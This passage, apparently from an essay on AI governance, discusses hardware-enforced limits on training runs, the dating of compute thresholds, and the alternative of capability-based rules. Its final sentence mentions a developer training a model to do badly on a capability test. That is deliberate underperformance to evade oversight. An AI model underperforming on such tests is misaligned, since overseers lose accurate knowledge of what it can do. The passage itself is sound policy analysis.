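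Someone also has to find a good rule for which training runs to forbid before a chip can reliably enforce it, as with the arbiter for Christiano's box. Shavit's rules rely largely on the amount of computation because inspectors can measure it, but Buterin warned that such limits go out of date. He cited DeepSeek's V3, a leading model that reportedly cost only $6 million to train, and newer models that use more of their computation when answering questions. A rule based on a model's abilities would avoid that problem, but a developer could train the model to do badly on the test.
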